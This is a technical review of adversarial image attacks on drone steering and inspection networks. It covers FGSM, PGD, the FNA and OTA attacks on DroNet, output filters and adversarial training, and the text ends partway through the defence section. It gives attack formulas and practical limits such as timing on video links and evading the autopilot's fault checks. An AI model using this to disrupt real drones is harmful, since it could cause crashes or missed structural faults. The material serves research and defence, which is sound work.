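# Adversarial perturbations against vision and regression models in drone navigation and inspection

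## How small image changes mislead a drone's vision models

Many drones carry a camera and a neural network, a program that learns from examples how to turn an image into an answer. The answer may be a steering angle, the position of a person to follow, an estimate of the drone's own motion, or a label marking concrete as cracked or sound. An adversarial perturbation is a change to the network's input, chosen to make that answer wrong. The change can be too small for a person to notice when comparing the original and altered images.

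A classification model outputs a label, while a regression model outputs a continuous number, such as a steering angle. Drones use both. Most early research on these attacks dealt with classification, and much of the evidence on regression comes from self-driving cars. Steering a car and steering a drone are similar enough that Loquercio, Maqueda and colleagues (2018), in *DroNet*, taught a drone to steer using images recorded from a car.

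### From the camera to the motors, or to a report

*A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management (UTM)* (Sharifi, Ghazanfari and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual layout of a small drone. An onboard computer processes the sensor data and runs the flight logic, a flight controller keeps the aircraft stable and on its path, and radio links connect both to a ground station. If a neural network steers the drone, software resizes each camera frame to a fixed, smaller size before passing it to the network. Other software then limits and smooths the network's output and converts it into a speed and a heading, which the flight controller turns into motor commands. The drone moves, and the camera takes its next picture from the new position.

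On an inspection drone, a network may label regions of the camera image for a report that an engineer uses to decide what to repair. Hanfeld, Höhne and colleagues (2023), in *Flying Adversarial Patches*, point out that the output of one such network, built for bridges, has no influence on the drone's flight. A wrong label from that network therefore can't make the drone crash, but it can do harm later if a crack grows because nobody looked at it. Until then, someone can still recheck the image, whereas a wrong steering output affects the flight before anyone can check it.

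An attacker can reach either path through the video link, the onboard software or the scene in front of the camera. Many consumer drones send video without encryption, according to Sharifi and colleagues. The lack of encryption matters most when the network runs on a separate computer on the ground, as in the DroNet experiments, where the drone sent its frames over Wi-Fi.

An attacker with access to the onboard software can change more than the images. *ASGARD* (2026), a paper on protecting learned flight controllers, assumes an attacker who overwrites the network's output commands, which must stay in writable memory because the drone recomputes them at every step. Someone with that access has little need for an adversarial image. Nguyen, Lee and Husain (2026), in *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms*, tested both kinds of attack on small research vehicles.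 Overwriting the steering output took almost no computation and pushed the vehicle consistently to one side, while a strong image attack on the same hardware slowed the whole system down. Changing pixels therefore makes most sense for an attacker who can reach the images but not the commands, or who wants the images to look normal to anyone who checks them.

Anyone can alter the scene in front of a drone's camera without touching the drone's electronics. Nguyen and colleagues projected false lane lines onto the floor. A printed pattern works the same way, because the camera accurately records whatever is in view.

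### Gradients and the fast gradient sign method

An image $x$ is a long list of pixel values between 0 and 1, and $\theta$ denotes the network's internal weights. The loss $L(\theta, x, y)$ measures how wrong the network's output is when the correct answer is $y$. Training computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, which gives the effect of each weight on the loss, and then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss. An attacker leaves the weights alone and computes the gradient with respect to the image, $\nabla_x L$, which the same procedure can compute just as easily. This gradient contains one number per pixel, the rate at which the loss grows as that pixel gets brighter.

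Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, turned this into the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM:

$$x' = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y))$$

The sign function keeps only whether each entry is positive or negative. The attack therefore changes every pixel by the same small amount $\epsilon$, making it brighter or darker, whichever raises the error. This amount is the perturbation budget, the largest change the attack may make to any pixel.

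Goodfellow and colleagues explained the effect with a linear model, one whose output is a weighted sum of the pixels. If the image has $n$ pixels and the weights have mean absolute value $m$, the attack shifts the output by $\epsilon \cdot m \cdot n$. Take a grey image of 200 by 200 pixels, so $n$ is 40,000. Let the budget be 0.005, a little more than one step on the usual scale of 256 grey levels, and let the mean absolute gradient be 0.001. Then

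$$0.005 \times 0.001 \times 40{,}000 = 0.2$$

Each pixel contributes only a few millionths on average, but all 40,000 contributions shift the output in the same direction. If the output is a steering command between −1 and 1, they add up to a fifth of full deflection. On DroNet's scale, where 1 stands for 90 degrees, that would be an unwanted turn of 18 degrees.

Random noise of the same strength has almost no effect. If each pixel moves randomly up or down by 0.005, the contributions mostly cancel, and with equal weights the typical shift is about 0.001, two hundred times smaller than the shift from an attack. A camera network that copes well with sensor noise may therefore still fail under attack. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this on a network that classifies handwritten digits. The network misclassified 89.4% of FGSM images, and after training with random noise it still misclassified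 between 86% and 90%.

Real networks are not linear, so the worked example is not an accurate model of one. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that networks' outputs bend more often along the line from an image to its FGSM version than along a random line, which contradicts the assumption behind the linear explanation. FGSM still works in practice, but because it takes one large step in a direction computed at the original image, it can miss nearby images that cause much larger errors.

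### Many small steps

The basic iterative method, BIM, repeats FGSM with a smaller step and recomputes the gradient each time. Projected gradient descent, PGD, is its more general form and has become the standard test. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write the update in essentially this form:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\left(x^t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\right)$$

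Here $x^t$ is the image after $t$ steps, $\alpha$ is the step size, and $S$ is the set of perturbations the attacker may use. $\Pi$ is the projection, which returns the image to the nearest allowed one whenever a step leaves the set. With a budget of 0.005, a pixel that started at 0.400 and reached 0.407 goes back to 0.405.

Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The runs ended at many different perturbations but reached nearly the same loss. The team conjectured from this that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better than PGD. Their evidence comes from experiments on small image classifiers and does not prove that PGD finds the worst case.

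The meaning of a budget depends on how one measures the change. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2020) list three common measures, or norms, in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Deep Learning*. The table applies them to the example's 200 by 200 image, first with every pixel changed by 0.005 and then with a small square turned from black to white.

| Norm | What it measures | Every pixel changed by 0.005 | A 20 by 20 square, black to white |
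|---|---|---|---|
| $L_0$ | Number of changed pixels | 40,000 | 400 |
| $L_2$ | Straight-line distance between the images | 1 | 20 |
| $L_\infty$ | Largest change to any pixel | 0.005 | 1 |

A perturbation budget written as 8/255 is nearly always an $L_\infty$ budget, which means that no pixel may change by more than 8 of the 255 brightness steps. A network that withstands every change within that budget may still fail when someone puts up a sticker, because the sticker changes a small share of the pixels by far more than 8 steps.

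### When there is no label to flip

An attack on a classifier succeeds when the label changes. A steering angle always changes a little, so somebody has to decide how much is too much. Machiraju and Balasubramanian (2020), in *A Little Fog for a Large Turn*, set the two definitions side by side. For a classifier $f$ the attack must change the top-scoring class. For a regression network $N$ it must move the output by at least a chosen amount $\tau$:

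$$\|N(x') - N(x)\| \geq \tau$$

Whether an attack counts as successful depends on the threshold $\tau$. Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *An Analysis of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Autonomous Driving Models*, counted an attack on three car-steering networks as successful when the output moved by more than 0.3 on a scale from −1 to 1. They chose that value partly because an error of this size adds up to a large displacement on the road, and they showed that success rates fall as the threshold rises. The shift of 0.2 in the worked example would be a failed attack by their rule, although it is about twice the ordinary error of their networks. Raising the budget from 0.005 to 0.0075, which is still less than two grey levels, brings the same attack to the threshold.

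*Are Self-Driving Cars Secure?* (Chernikova, Oprea and colleagues, 2019) treats one steering task as both classification and regression. In the classification version, the network chose between left, straight and right, and the attack could force any class the attacker chose. In the regression version, the attack increased the squared error, by a factor of more than 20 on a tenth of the images. In one example, the predicted angle moved from −4.25 to −2.25 degrees. The paper's boundary between "left" and "straight" corresponds to 3.75 degrees, so that shift would have changed the label, but an equal shift from −2.25 to −0.25 would not. Neither the label nor the squared error shows whether a two-degree change matters to the vehicle.

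The evaluator also has to choose what to compare the attacked output with. Deng and colleagues used the network's original output, while Chernikova and colleagues used the true angle. If the original output was wrong, a large deviation from it can be an improvement. Comparing with the true value avoids this problem but assumes, as *Adversarial Attacks, Regression, and Numerical Stability Regularization* (2018) states, that the perturbation has not changed the right answer. That assumption is reasonable for faint noise on a road image but may not hold for an object placed in a drone's path.

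An untargeted attack pushes the model's output away from the correct value in any direction, while a targeted attack pushes it toward a value the attacker has chosen. Targeted attacks are harder, but an attacker needs one to lead a drone to a particular place.

### What the attacker knows, and how far one perturbation reaches

In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the whole model, including its weights, and can compute the gradients directly. In a black-box attack, the attacker doesn't know the model's internals, but can query it and study its outputs, or build a similar model and find a perturbation that may also fool the target. In a grey-box attack, the attacker knows the architecture but not the weights.

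For steering networks, the difference between white-box and black-box attacks can be large. Against the three models that Deng and colleagues tested, four of five white-box attacks succeeded 98% of the time on average, but the average for all five fell to 4% in the black-box setting. They concluded that makers should keep their models confidential. Ren and colleagues, however, report that transferred attacks regularly defeat undefended image classifiers. The strict threshold of 0.3 may account for part of the difference between these findings. Confidentiality also doesn't protect a drone that uses published weights, such as DroNet's.

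A perturbation made for one frame is of little use a moment later, when the drone has moved. A universal perturbation works across many images. To make one, the attacker runs through a collection of images and keeps adjusting a single perturbation until it misleads the network on most of them. The attack then needs no further computation during the flight. An adversarial patch is a pattern confined to one area of the image. The attacker can print it and place it in the scene, but everyone can then see it. As Hanfeld and colleagues explain, a patch is a universal perturbation that needs no access to the image data.

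### Limits that the real world sets

An attack is constraint-aware if it uses only changes that the attacker could really make. The oldest such constraint, and the simplest to state, is the pixel budget, which limits how much the attacker may change an image's pixels. It suits an attacker who alters images on the video link and wants to go unnoticed, but it is of little use for describing a printed pattern, which doesn't have to be faint.

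A printed pattern is limited by where an attacker can physically place it. Hanfeld and colleagues describe an attack on a bridge-inspection network that allowed changes only on physical objects and only in printable colours. The pattern also has to keep working as distance, viewing angle and light change, so attackers optimise it over many random shifts, scalings and noise patterns at once.

The drone's own fault detector sets a further limit. Jung, Hong and Yoon (2025), in *GPS Spoofing Attacks on AI-based Navigation Systems with Obstacle Avoidance in UAV*, explain how it works in PX4, a widely used autopilot. The software predicts the drone's state from its last estimate, compares the prediction with the new sensor reading, and corrects the estimate by a fraction $K$ of the difference:

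$$\text{new estimate} = \text{prediction} + K \times (\text{reading} - \text{expected reading})$$

If a sensor reading differs too much from the value PX4 predicts, PX4 ignores it, and a long run of ignored readings suggests a fault or an attack. Jung and colleagues first attacked a learned navigation system without this check, so they could use any false position. Then they allowed only readings that PX4 would accept. Collisions were possible in both settings, but in the second the attacker had a much smaller range of false positions to choose from.

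A drone's other sensors can expose an attack on its camera images. Khazraei, Meng and Pajic (2023), in *Stealthy Perception-based Attacks on Unmanned Aerial Vehicles*, note that a false image which disturbs the flight also affects the GPS and motion readings, where a detector is likely to notice it. To stay hidden, their simulated attack had to falsify the camera image and the other sensor readings together, and make the deviation grow smoothly, in keeping with the drone's dynamics. They measured success by the distance in metres between the drone and its target, which is more informative than the change in a network's output. How much the other sensors constrain an attack depends on what they measure. For example, GPS can contradict a false estimate of the drone's own position, but not a false estimate of where a person it is following is standing.

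### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

Adversarial training means training the network on perturbed inputs so that it learns to answer them correctly. Mądry and colleagues gave it the form that the field still uses:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

The inner part, $\max_{\delta \in S}$, is the attack, which finds the allowed perturbation $\delta$ that maximizes the loss for a given image. The $\mathbb{E}$ averages this worst-case loss over images and correct answers from the data $D$. The outer part, $\min_\theta$, is the training, which finds weights that make the average small. In practice the two alternate: for each batch of images, the computer runs PGD against the current network, then updates the weights on the perturbed images with their original answers. Since every PGD step needs its own gradient, training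 takes several times as much computation as usual. For a regression model, the squared error replaces the classification loss, and the rest of the formula can stay the same.

If the worst-case loss on an image is small, no perturbation in the allowed set $S$ can cause a large error on that image. This guarantee covers only $S$, so training against faint noise does not guarantee robustness to patches. It also requires the inner search to find the true maximum loss, which projected gradient descent (PGD) cannot ensure.

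Early results showed that training on adversarial images makes networks more robust, but only partly. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a digit-recognition network on an even mix of clean and FGSM images, which cut its error rate on FGSM images from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry and colleagues trained networks against PGD. Under their strongest attacks, accuracy was 89% on handwritten digits but only 46% on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. The team also found that a robust network needs considerably more capacity than an ordinary one, which is awkward for a small drone with little onboard computing power.

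A defence also has to be tested against adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of that defence, because attacks that predate it are a weak test. Ren and colleagues note that adaptive attacks broke seven of nine defences presented at one machine-learning conference in 2018.

### Why stored images are not enough

The easiest experiment is an open-loop test, in which researchers perturb recorded images and measure the change in the model's output. In a closed-loop test, the output moves the drone, in simulation or in reality, and so determines the next image.

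Even without an attacker, two models with identical error on stored data can differ dramatically in how well they drive, as Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018) found in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*. *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (2020) reports that across 45 models, mean squared error correlated with driving success at only 0.39. In *ChauffeurNet* (2018), the model with fewer errors on 10,000 stored examples was by far the worse driver. *LaWanle* (2026) still describes gains on stored data as an unreliable guide to closed-loop performance.

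An attack that often fools a detector may still have no effect on how the vehicle behaves. In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) tested published patterns that hide stop signs from a detector. The best pattern made the detector miss the sign 71.2% of the time. They then fed the measured detection rates into a simulated car with object tracking, planning and braking, travelling at 25 to 35 miles per hour. The car never ran a stop sign. It only had to register the sign before its last chance to brake, about 15 metres away at 30 miles per hour, and the patterns did not suppress enough detections at that range to keep it from doing so.

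The 71.2% figure is an average over nine distance bands, and in the five farthest the detector never found even the unaltered sign. Scored the same way, the unaltered sign would reach about 66%.

Vehicles are still vulnerable. When Wang and colleagues redesigned the attack around the distances at which the car has to decide, the violation rate rose by around 70 percentage points. Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri warn in *Securing (Vision-Based) Autonomous Systems* that planning and control can also amplify an error instead of absorbing it. At 2 metres per second, a steady heading error of 18 degrees carries a drone sideways by about 0.6 metres every second. The drift stays small if the next images lead the network to steer back, but if the perturbation persists from frame to frame, the drone can hit a corridor wall within a few seconds.

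Stored images also leave out timing. When Nguyen and colleagues ran PGD live on their vehicles, the repeated gradient steps took up computing time inside the control loop, and the frame rate dropped. A monitor can detect this slowdown, which also makes the vehicle steer by older images.

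## Attacks on DroNet, a network that steers a drone from one camera

DroNet is a small neural network that flies a drone along streets and corridors using one forward-looking camera. Loquercio and colleagues published its code, training images and the weights they flew with, so the model is available to anyone planning a white-box attack. In *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses for Deep-Learning-Based Unmanned Aerial Vehicles*, Tian, Wang and colleagues (2022) developed two white-box attacks, to their knowledge the first work on attacking drones that rely on deep learning. An earlier attack by Chernikova and colleagues on car steering raised the mean squared error 69-fold in the worst case. It used driving images from Udacity, an online school whose recordings were also used to train DroNet to steer.

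### One image in, two numbers out

DroNet takes a greyscale image of 200 by 200 pixels and outputs a steering value $s$ between −1 and 1 and a collision probability $p$ between 0 and 1. Loquercio and colleagues point out that $p$ is, strictly speaking, an index of the network's uncertainty. The network has eight layers and about 320,000 weights. The two outputs share every layer except the last, so altering the image usually changes both outputs.

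Each Udacity image came with the driver's steering angle. For collisions, the team mounted a camera on a bicycle's handlebars and rode toward obstacles in a city, which gave about 32,000 images. They labelled frames far from an obstacle 0 and frames very close to one 1. On test images, DroNet's root-mean-square steering error was 0.109, or about 10 degrees, compared with 0.213 for always predicting "straight ahead". It classified 95.4% of the collision images correctly.

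The flight software passes both numbers through a low-pass filter, which mixes each new value with the previous command so that abrupt changes arrive gradually:

$$v_k = (1-\alpha)\,v_{k-1} + \alpha\,(1-p_k)\,V_{\max}$$

$$h_k = (1-\beta)\,h_{k-1} + \beta\,\tfrac{\pi}{2}\,s_k$$

Here $v_k$ is the commanded forward speed after frame $k$, $V_{\max}$ is the top speed for the flight, and $h_k$ is the commanded yaw angle, or how far the drone should turn about its vertical axis. A collision value of 0 means full speed and 1 means stop. Loquercio and colleagues chose $\alpha = 0.7$ and $\beta = 0.5$ by trial to balance smooth flight against quick reactions. DroNet has no memory of earlier frames, so past images influence the commands only through this filter. The speed command depends on $p$ alone, so a falsely low value removes the only signal that makes the drone brake.

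In the original flights, a Parrot Bebop 2 hobby drone sent 30 images a second over Wi-Fi to a laptop, which processed about 20 of them. Tian and colleagues assume an attacker on that link who changes the images before they reach DroNet. They computed the attacks on a workstation, using the public images and the trained model, and therefore measured changes in DroNet's outputs, not in a drone's flight path. Marcello (2025) reproduces the algorithms and result tables in lecture slides with the same title, and the figures below come from those slides.

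The attacks perturb the 200 by 200 pixel image that the network receives. A drone's video link usually carries larger, compressed frames, so a real attacker would need a perturbation that survives decompression and resizing.

### FNA: one step on the most influential pixels

The forward derivative-based nontargeted attack (FNA) changes the image once, without repeated search. It works as follows, where $F_1$ is the steering value and $F_2$ is the collision value.

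1. Compute the Jacobian, the full set of derivatives of both outputs with respect to every pixel. For DroNet that makes 80,000 numbers, two per pixel.
2. Give each pixel an influence score, the sum of the absolute derivatives: $a_i = |\partial F_1/\partial x_i| + |\partial F_2/\partial x_i|$.
3. Keep the share $\gamma$ of pixels with the highest scores and leave all the others unchanged.
4. For each pixel kept, add the derivatives with their signs: $r_i = \partial F_1/\partial x_i + \partial F_2/\partial x_i$. If $r_i$ is zero or positive, brighten the pixel by a fixed step $\theta$. If it is negative, darken the pixel by $\theta$.
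5. Clip the result so that every pixel stays between 0 and 1.

The first step takes its use of derivatives from *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2015), which used them to find the pixels that most push a classifier toward a wrong class. The 2015 attack changes a few pixels at a time, whereas FNA changes all its chosen pixels at once.

FGSM uses the gradient of a loss, and computing that loss requires the correct answer, which an attacker on a live video link doesn't have. The attacker could instead use the squared deviation from the network's own output, but that deviation and its gradient are both zero at the unaltered image, so a one-step attack would have no direction in which to change the image. FNA avoids both problems by differentiating the network's outputs directly.

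Choosing pixels by influence works well. Marcello reports that the output changes sharply even when $\gamma$ is small. This fits the finding of Loquercio and colleagues, who mapped the image regions behind DroNet's steering decisions and saw that the network relies mainly on line-like patterns, which fill only a small part of most images.

The sign rule in step 4 is weaker, because it adds together two outputs that a pixel may push in opposite directions. Take three pixels with invented derivatives:

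| Pixel | Effect on steering | Effect on collision value | Influence score | Signed sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +3 | −2 | 5 | +1 |
| B | −2 | +3 | 5 | +1 |
| C | +1 | +1 | 2 | +2 |

If $\gamma$ allows two pixels to be changed, FNA picks A and B and brightens both. In units of the step $\theta$, steering then changes by $3 - 2 = 1$ and the collision value by $-2 + 3 = 1$, a combined deviation of $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.4. Brightening A and darkening B would have changed steering by +5 and the collision value by −5, a deviation of about 7.1. The sign rule therefore loses four fifths of the possible effect in this case. Changing only pixel C, which FNA does not pick, would have caused the same deviation as brightening both A and B.

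Although its name doesn't suggest a direction, FNA's rule of brightening every pixel with a positive signed sum and darkening the rest raises the total $F_1 + F_2$, at least for small steps. When most of that rise comes from the collision value, the drone brakes. To make the drone fly on toward an obstacle, an attacker needs to lower the collision value, which FNA isn't designed to do.

*Kidnapping Deep Learning-based Multirotors using Optimized Flying Adversarial Patches* (2023) argues that in both of Tian and colleagues' attacks, the attacker has no control over the outcome and might even improve the network's answer. For FNA, this criticism is right about any single flight, because the attacker knows roughly which way the total will move but not how it will divide between turning and braking.

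### OTA: searching for the smallest sufficient change

The optimisation-based targeted attack, OTA, starts from the result the attacker wants. It looks for the smallest change to the image that moves the outputs by at least $\tau$:

$$\min_{x'} \|x' - x\|_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|F(x') - F(x)\|_2 \geq \tau$$

Two obstacles stand in the way of solving this by gradient descent. The first is that pixel values must stay between 0 and 1, and a gradient step can overshoot. Tian and colleagues borrow a substitution from earlier attacks on classifiers and write each pixel as

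$$x' = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\tanh(w) + 1\right)$$

The value of tanh always lies between −1 and 1, so the search can adjust $w$ freely and $x'$ will stay in range. A $w$ of 0 gives mid-grey, 2 gives nearly white and −2 gives nearly black.

The other obstacle is the condition on the output, which OTA replaces with a penalty:

$$\min_w \; \|x' - x\|_2^2 + c \cdot \max\{0,\; \tau - \|F(x') - F(x)\|_2\}$$

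With a target of 0.5, the penalty is 0.2 times $c$ for an image that has moved the outputs by 0.3, and zero for an image that has moved them by 0.5 or more. The constant $c$ sets the weight of this penalty relative to the size of the perturbation. If $c$ is too small, the optimization favors a faint perturbation that misses the target. If $c$ is very large, the optimization reaches the target but does little to keep the perturbation faint. OTA therefore runs a binary search over $c$, trying a smaller value after a success and a larger one after a failure. Tian and colleagues used 10 values of $c$ per image, with 1,000 gradient steps for each.

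Despite the word "targeted" in its name, OTA fixes only the size of the error. Suppose DroNet outputs a steering value of 0.1 and a collision value of 0.2, and the attacker sets $\tau = 0.5$. All of these results meet the target exactly:

| Steering value | Collision value | What the command becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.2 | A sharp turn to one side |
| −0.4 | 0.2 | A turn to the other side |
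| 0.1 | 0.7 | Hardly any turn, speed cut to 30% of maximum |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | A moderate turn, speed cut to 40% |

The optimisation produces whichever result needs the smallest change to the image, so the attacker can't choose left or right. *Kidnapping Deep Learning-based Multirotors using Optimized Flying Adversarial Patches* therefore classes OTA as untargeted. The paper's own attack, by contrast, lets the attacker choose a position for the drone to fly to.

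### The price of a larger error

Tian and colleagues ran OTA with five targets. The relative input change below is the $L_2$ norm of the perturbation divided by the $L_2$ norm of the original image. The grey-level column converts this ratio into a typical (root-mean-square) change per pixel on the 256-level scale, for an image of medium brightness. The second column shows how far the steering command would turn if all the error went into steering.

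| Target $\tau$ | If all in steering | Relative input change | Typical pixel change, grey levels | Average output change | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9° | 0.056 | 7 | 0.119 | 100% |
| 0.25 | 22.5° | 0.109 | 14 | 0.275 | 99.93% |
| 0.5 | 45° | 0.163 | 21 | 0.519 | 98.45% |
| 0.75 | 67.5° | 0.186 | 24 | 0.724 | 93.66% |
| 1.0 | 90° | 0.249 | 32 | 0.902 | 89.15% |

An attack succeeds if the combined change in the two outputs reaches $\tau$. The rates are for the network before Tian and colleagues tried adversarial training and distillation on it. The attack has a perfect score in the first row, but a change of 0.1 is smaller than DroNet's ordinary steering error. When $\tau$ is 0.25 or higher, the attack does more damage than replacing the steering output with "straight ahead" would.

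In the last two rows, the average output change is below the target, which is possible only if the average includes failed attempts. At $\tau = 1.0$, the 89.15% of images that succeeded contribute at least 0.892 to the average of 0.902, which leaves at most about 0.01 for the rest. The failed images therefore changed the outputs by less than about 0.1 on average. On these images, about one in nine, either OTA barely changed the output or the program returned the image nearly unchanged after a failure.

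In their abstract, Tian and colleagues call the images from both attacks imperceptible. This is plausible for FNA, because their published examples use a step of 0.005 on 25% of the pixels, which changes 10,000 pixels by little more than one grey level each. Marcello reports that hardly perceptible changes of this kind can raise the collision value from 0 to 1.

The word fits OTA less well as the target grows. The published example images use $\tau = 0.25$, where pixels typically change by around 14 grey levels, well above the common budget of 8/255. At $\tau = 1.0$ the typical change is 32 grey levels, four times that budget, which would look like heavy grain to anyone watching the video if it were spread over the image as fine noise. A test with human viewers, or with an automatic detector on the link, would settle whether the word fits. The $L_2$ norm can't, because a gentle change in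 overall brightness can have as high a norm as grain and be much less noticeable.

OTA's changes are also oddly large, so DroNet may well be easier to fool than the OTA table suggests. On a medium-bright image, the FNA settings above give a relative input change of about 0.005, a tenth of what OTA uses to reach its easiest target. OTA minimises the perturbation, so it should not need a larger one than FNA's single crude step. FNA's examples may be favourable images, but OTA's search may also be at fault. In the pseudocode on Marcello's slides, the update follows the gradient of the penalty alone, without $c$ or the term that keeps the image close to the original. Run literally from its random starting point, that procedure would produce images resembling noise, with changes far larger than those in the table, so the actual program must have differed from it. The binary search for $c$ is also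 coarse. Its upper limit is 100,000, and if the first value fails, nine halvings can't bring $c$ below about 195.

### Keeping up with a camera

FNA took about 0.105 seconds per image and OTA about 7.42 seconds, on a workstation with four Titan X graphics cards. The camera in the original DroNet flights delivered a frame every 0.033 seconds, and the network processed one every 0.05 seconds. Three more camera frames arrive while FNA processes one image, and more than 220 arrive while OTA does. In the time OTA takes, a drone flying at 1 metre per second covers over 7 metres.

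An attacker on the video link could hold back each frame until its perturbation is ready. With FNA this delays the video by a tenth of a second, and several processors working on successive frames could maintain the frame rate. With OTA the delay would be too long for the drone to fly by its camera. Reusing an old frame's perturbation would avoid the delay but works less well once the drone has moved.

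The two times are hard to compare directly. OTA makes up to 10,000 gradient steps per image, so each step took under a thousandth of a second, yet FNA took more than a hundred times as long to compute a single set of derivatives. Most likely, OTA processed many images together and the 7.42 seconds is an average over the batch. An attacker with one live frame would not get that speedup. FNA could be made faster, because it needs only the derivatives of a network that a laptop processor can run 20 times a second. A current graphics card should be able to compute them between two frames.

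Later attacks deal with the time limit in other ways. In *Learning When to Use Adaptive Adversarial Image Perturbations against Autonomous Vehicles*, Yoon, Jafarnejadsani and Voulgaris (2022) criticise existing methods for restarting a computationally intensive optimisation for each frame. Their attack generates perturbations in real time and continually estimates its current capability, so that it can hold off when it would probably fail. They tested it in simulation and on a small indoor drone in an office. *UniAda* (2026), an attack on three driving networks that output steering and acceleration, uses a universal perturbation instead.

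### What the filter removes and what it lets through

The filter equations show how much of a wrong output reaches the flight controller. Suppose an attack changes the steering value from 0 to 0.5, or 45 degrees, while a drone is flying straight. In a second case, an attack changes the collision value from 1 to 0 while a drone is stopped in front of an obstacle. For both cases, the table gives the commands under the original settings when the attack corrupts only frame 1 and when it corrupts every frame.

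| Frame | Yaw command, one bad frame | Yaw command, sustained | Speed command, one bad frame | Speed command, sustained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.5° | 22.5° | 70% | 70% |
| 2 | 11.3° | 33.8° | 21% | 91% |
| 3 | 5.6° | 39.4° | 6% | 97% |
| 4 | 2.8° | 42.2° | 2% | 99% |
| 5 | 1.4° | 43.6° | 1% | 100% |

The effect of a single bad frame almost disappears after five frames, or a quarter of a second at 20 frames a second. A drone needs time to turn or accelerate, so it would hardly leave its path in that time. With a top speed of 1 metre per second, one false "clear" frame adds at most 5 centimetres of commanded movement, which the filter spreads over several frames without reducing the total. The filter does little more than briefly delay a sustained attack, because after five frames the drone receives nearly the whole false command.

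Between these extremes, the effect depends on how often the attack succeeds and whether its errors are in the same direction. If it corrupts every third frame, always with the same 45-degree error, the yaw command averages 15 degrees. If it corrupts every frame but the error alternates between left and right, the command swings between +15 and −15 degrees and averages zero. OTA does not fix the direction of the error, so it could produce alternating errors. But successive frames are similar, and the smallest perturbation may well push the command the same way each time. Determining which occurs would require a test on consecutive frames.

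Stronger filtering would suppress single bad frames better but make normal flight worse. In *An Open Source and Open Hardware Deep Learning-powered Visual Navigation Engine*, Palossi, Conti and Benini (2019) put DroNet on a 27-gram drone and lowered $\alpha$ to 0.3. One false "clear" frame then brings a stopped drone's speed command to 30% of maximum instead of 70%. But when a real obstacle appears, the command is still at 34% after three frames, compared with about 3% at the original setting. In *Improving Autonomous Nano-drones Performance via Automated End-to-End Optimization and Deployment of DNNs*, Niculescu, Lamberti and colleagues (2026) chose 0.6 for speed and 0.7 for steering on a similar drone. They found that a lower steering value delayed the response and made the drone weave slowly about its path.

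These small drones also lack the attack route that Tian and colleagues assumed, because they run the network on board. Palossi and colleagues ran it at 6 to 18 frames a second. Niculescu and colleagues reached 19 frames a second and used Wi-Fi only for debugging and showing the video. *Distilling Tiny and Ultra-fast Deep Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation on Nano-UAVs* (2024) describes versions that run at 34 to 139 frames a second with Wi-Fi switched off. An attacker who can't reach the link has to get into the onboard software or change the scene. Higher frame rates leave less time to compute a perturbation, but they also let a sustained error pass through a filter sooner. A filter that takes five frames to follow the error does so in only 0.04 seconds at 139 frames a second, unless its settings change too.

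Niculescu and colleagues added a kind of memory for obstacles. They had noticed that the collision value sometimes jumped between above 0.8 and below 0.3 in front of the same obstacle. Their software therefore keeps a running total $I$ of how far $p$ lies above or below 0.3, limits it to the range from 0 to 3, and adds a fifth of it to $p$ before setting the speed:

$$v = v_{\text{target}}\,(1 - p - 0.2\,I)^2$$

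The result then passes through the low-pass filter. They designed this method to handle an unsure network, but it also weakens brief attacks. If the drone has stopped with $I$ at its limit, one false "clear" frame raises the speed command to only about 13% of the target. A sustained attack has to last longer than before, because $I$ falls by 0.3 per frame and takes ten frames to reach zero, about half a second at 19 frames a second.

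The same memory lets a moderate false alarm that lasts nearly stop the drone. Under the original DroNet rule, an attack that holds the collision value at 0.5 on a clear path would only halve the speed. With the memory, each such frame adds 0.2 to the total, and the drone has almost stopped after about 12 frames, or two thirds of a second.

A missed obstacle leaves much less time to recover. In one test, Niculescu and colleagues flew their drone at 1.41 metres per second and placed an obstacle 1.5 metres ahead of it. The drone stopped 0.42 metres short of the obstacle. At its original speed, it would cover that distance in 0.3 seconds, or fewer than six frames at 19 frames a second. If an attack held the collision value at zero for those frames, the drone would hit the obstacle even if every later output were correct.

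## Adversarial training and distillation for regression models

DroNet's output filter only delays a sustained attack by a few frames, so Tian and colleagues also tried to make the network itself harder to fool. They adapted two defences that others had developed for classifiers, adversarial training and defensive distillation, which trains a second network to imitate the first. They tested both against their OTA attack, which searches for the smallest image change that moves DroNet's two outputs by a combined amount $\tau$.

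### Retraining DroNet on perturbed images

For adversarial training, Tian and colleagues trained DroNet normally, ran OTA on the trained network to produce perturbed images, and then trained the network again on those images. The success rates below come from Marcello's slides. The last two columns show the share of images on which OTA missed its target.

| Target $\tau$ | OTA success, original network | OTA success, retrained network | OTA failure, original | OTA failure, retrained |
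|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100% | 98.21% | 0% | 1.79% |
| 0.25 | 99.93% | 97.61% | 0.07% | 2.39% |
| 0.5 | 98.45% | 92.15% | 1.55% | 7.85% |
| 0.75 | 93.66% | 87.63% | 6.34% | 12.37% |
| 1.0 | 89.15% | 81.32% | 10.85% | 18.68% |

At $\tau = 0.25$, the attack failed about 34 times as often, but the ratio is that large only because the attack had hardly ever failed before. On a drone that processes 20 frames a second, the attack would fail about once every two seconds.

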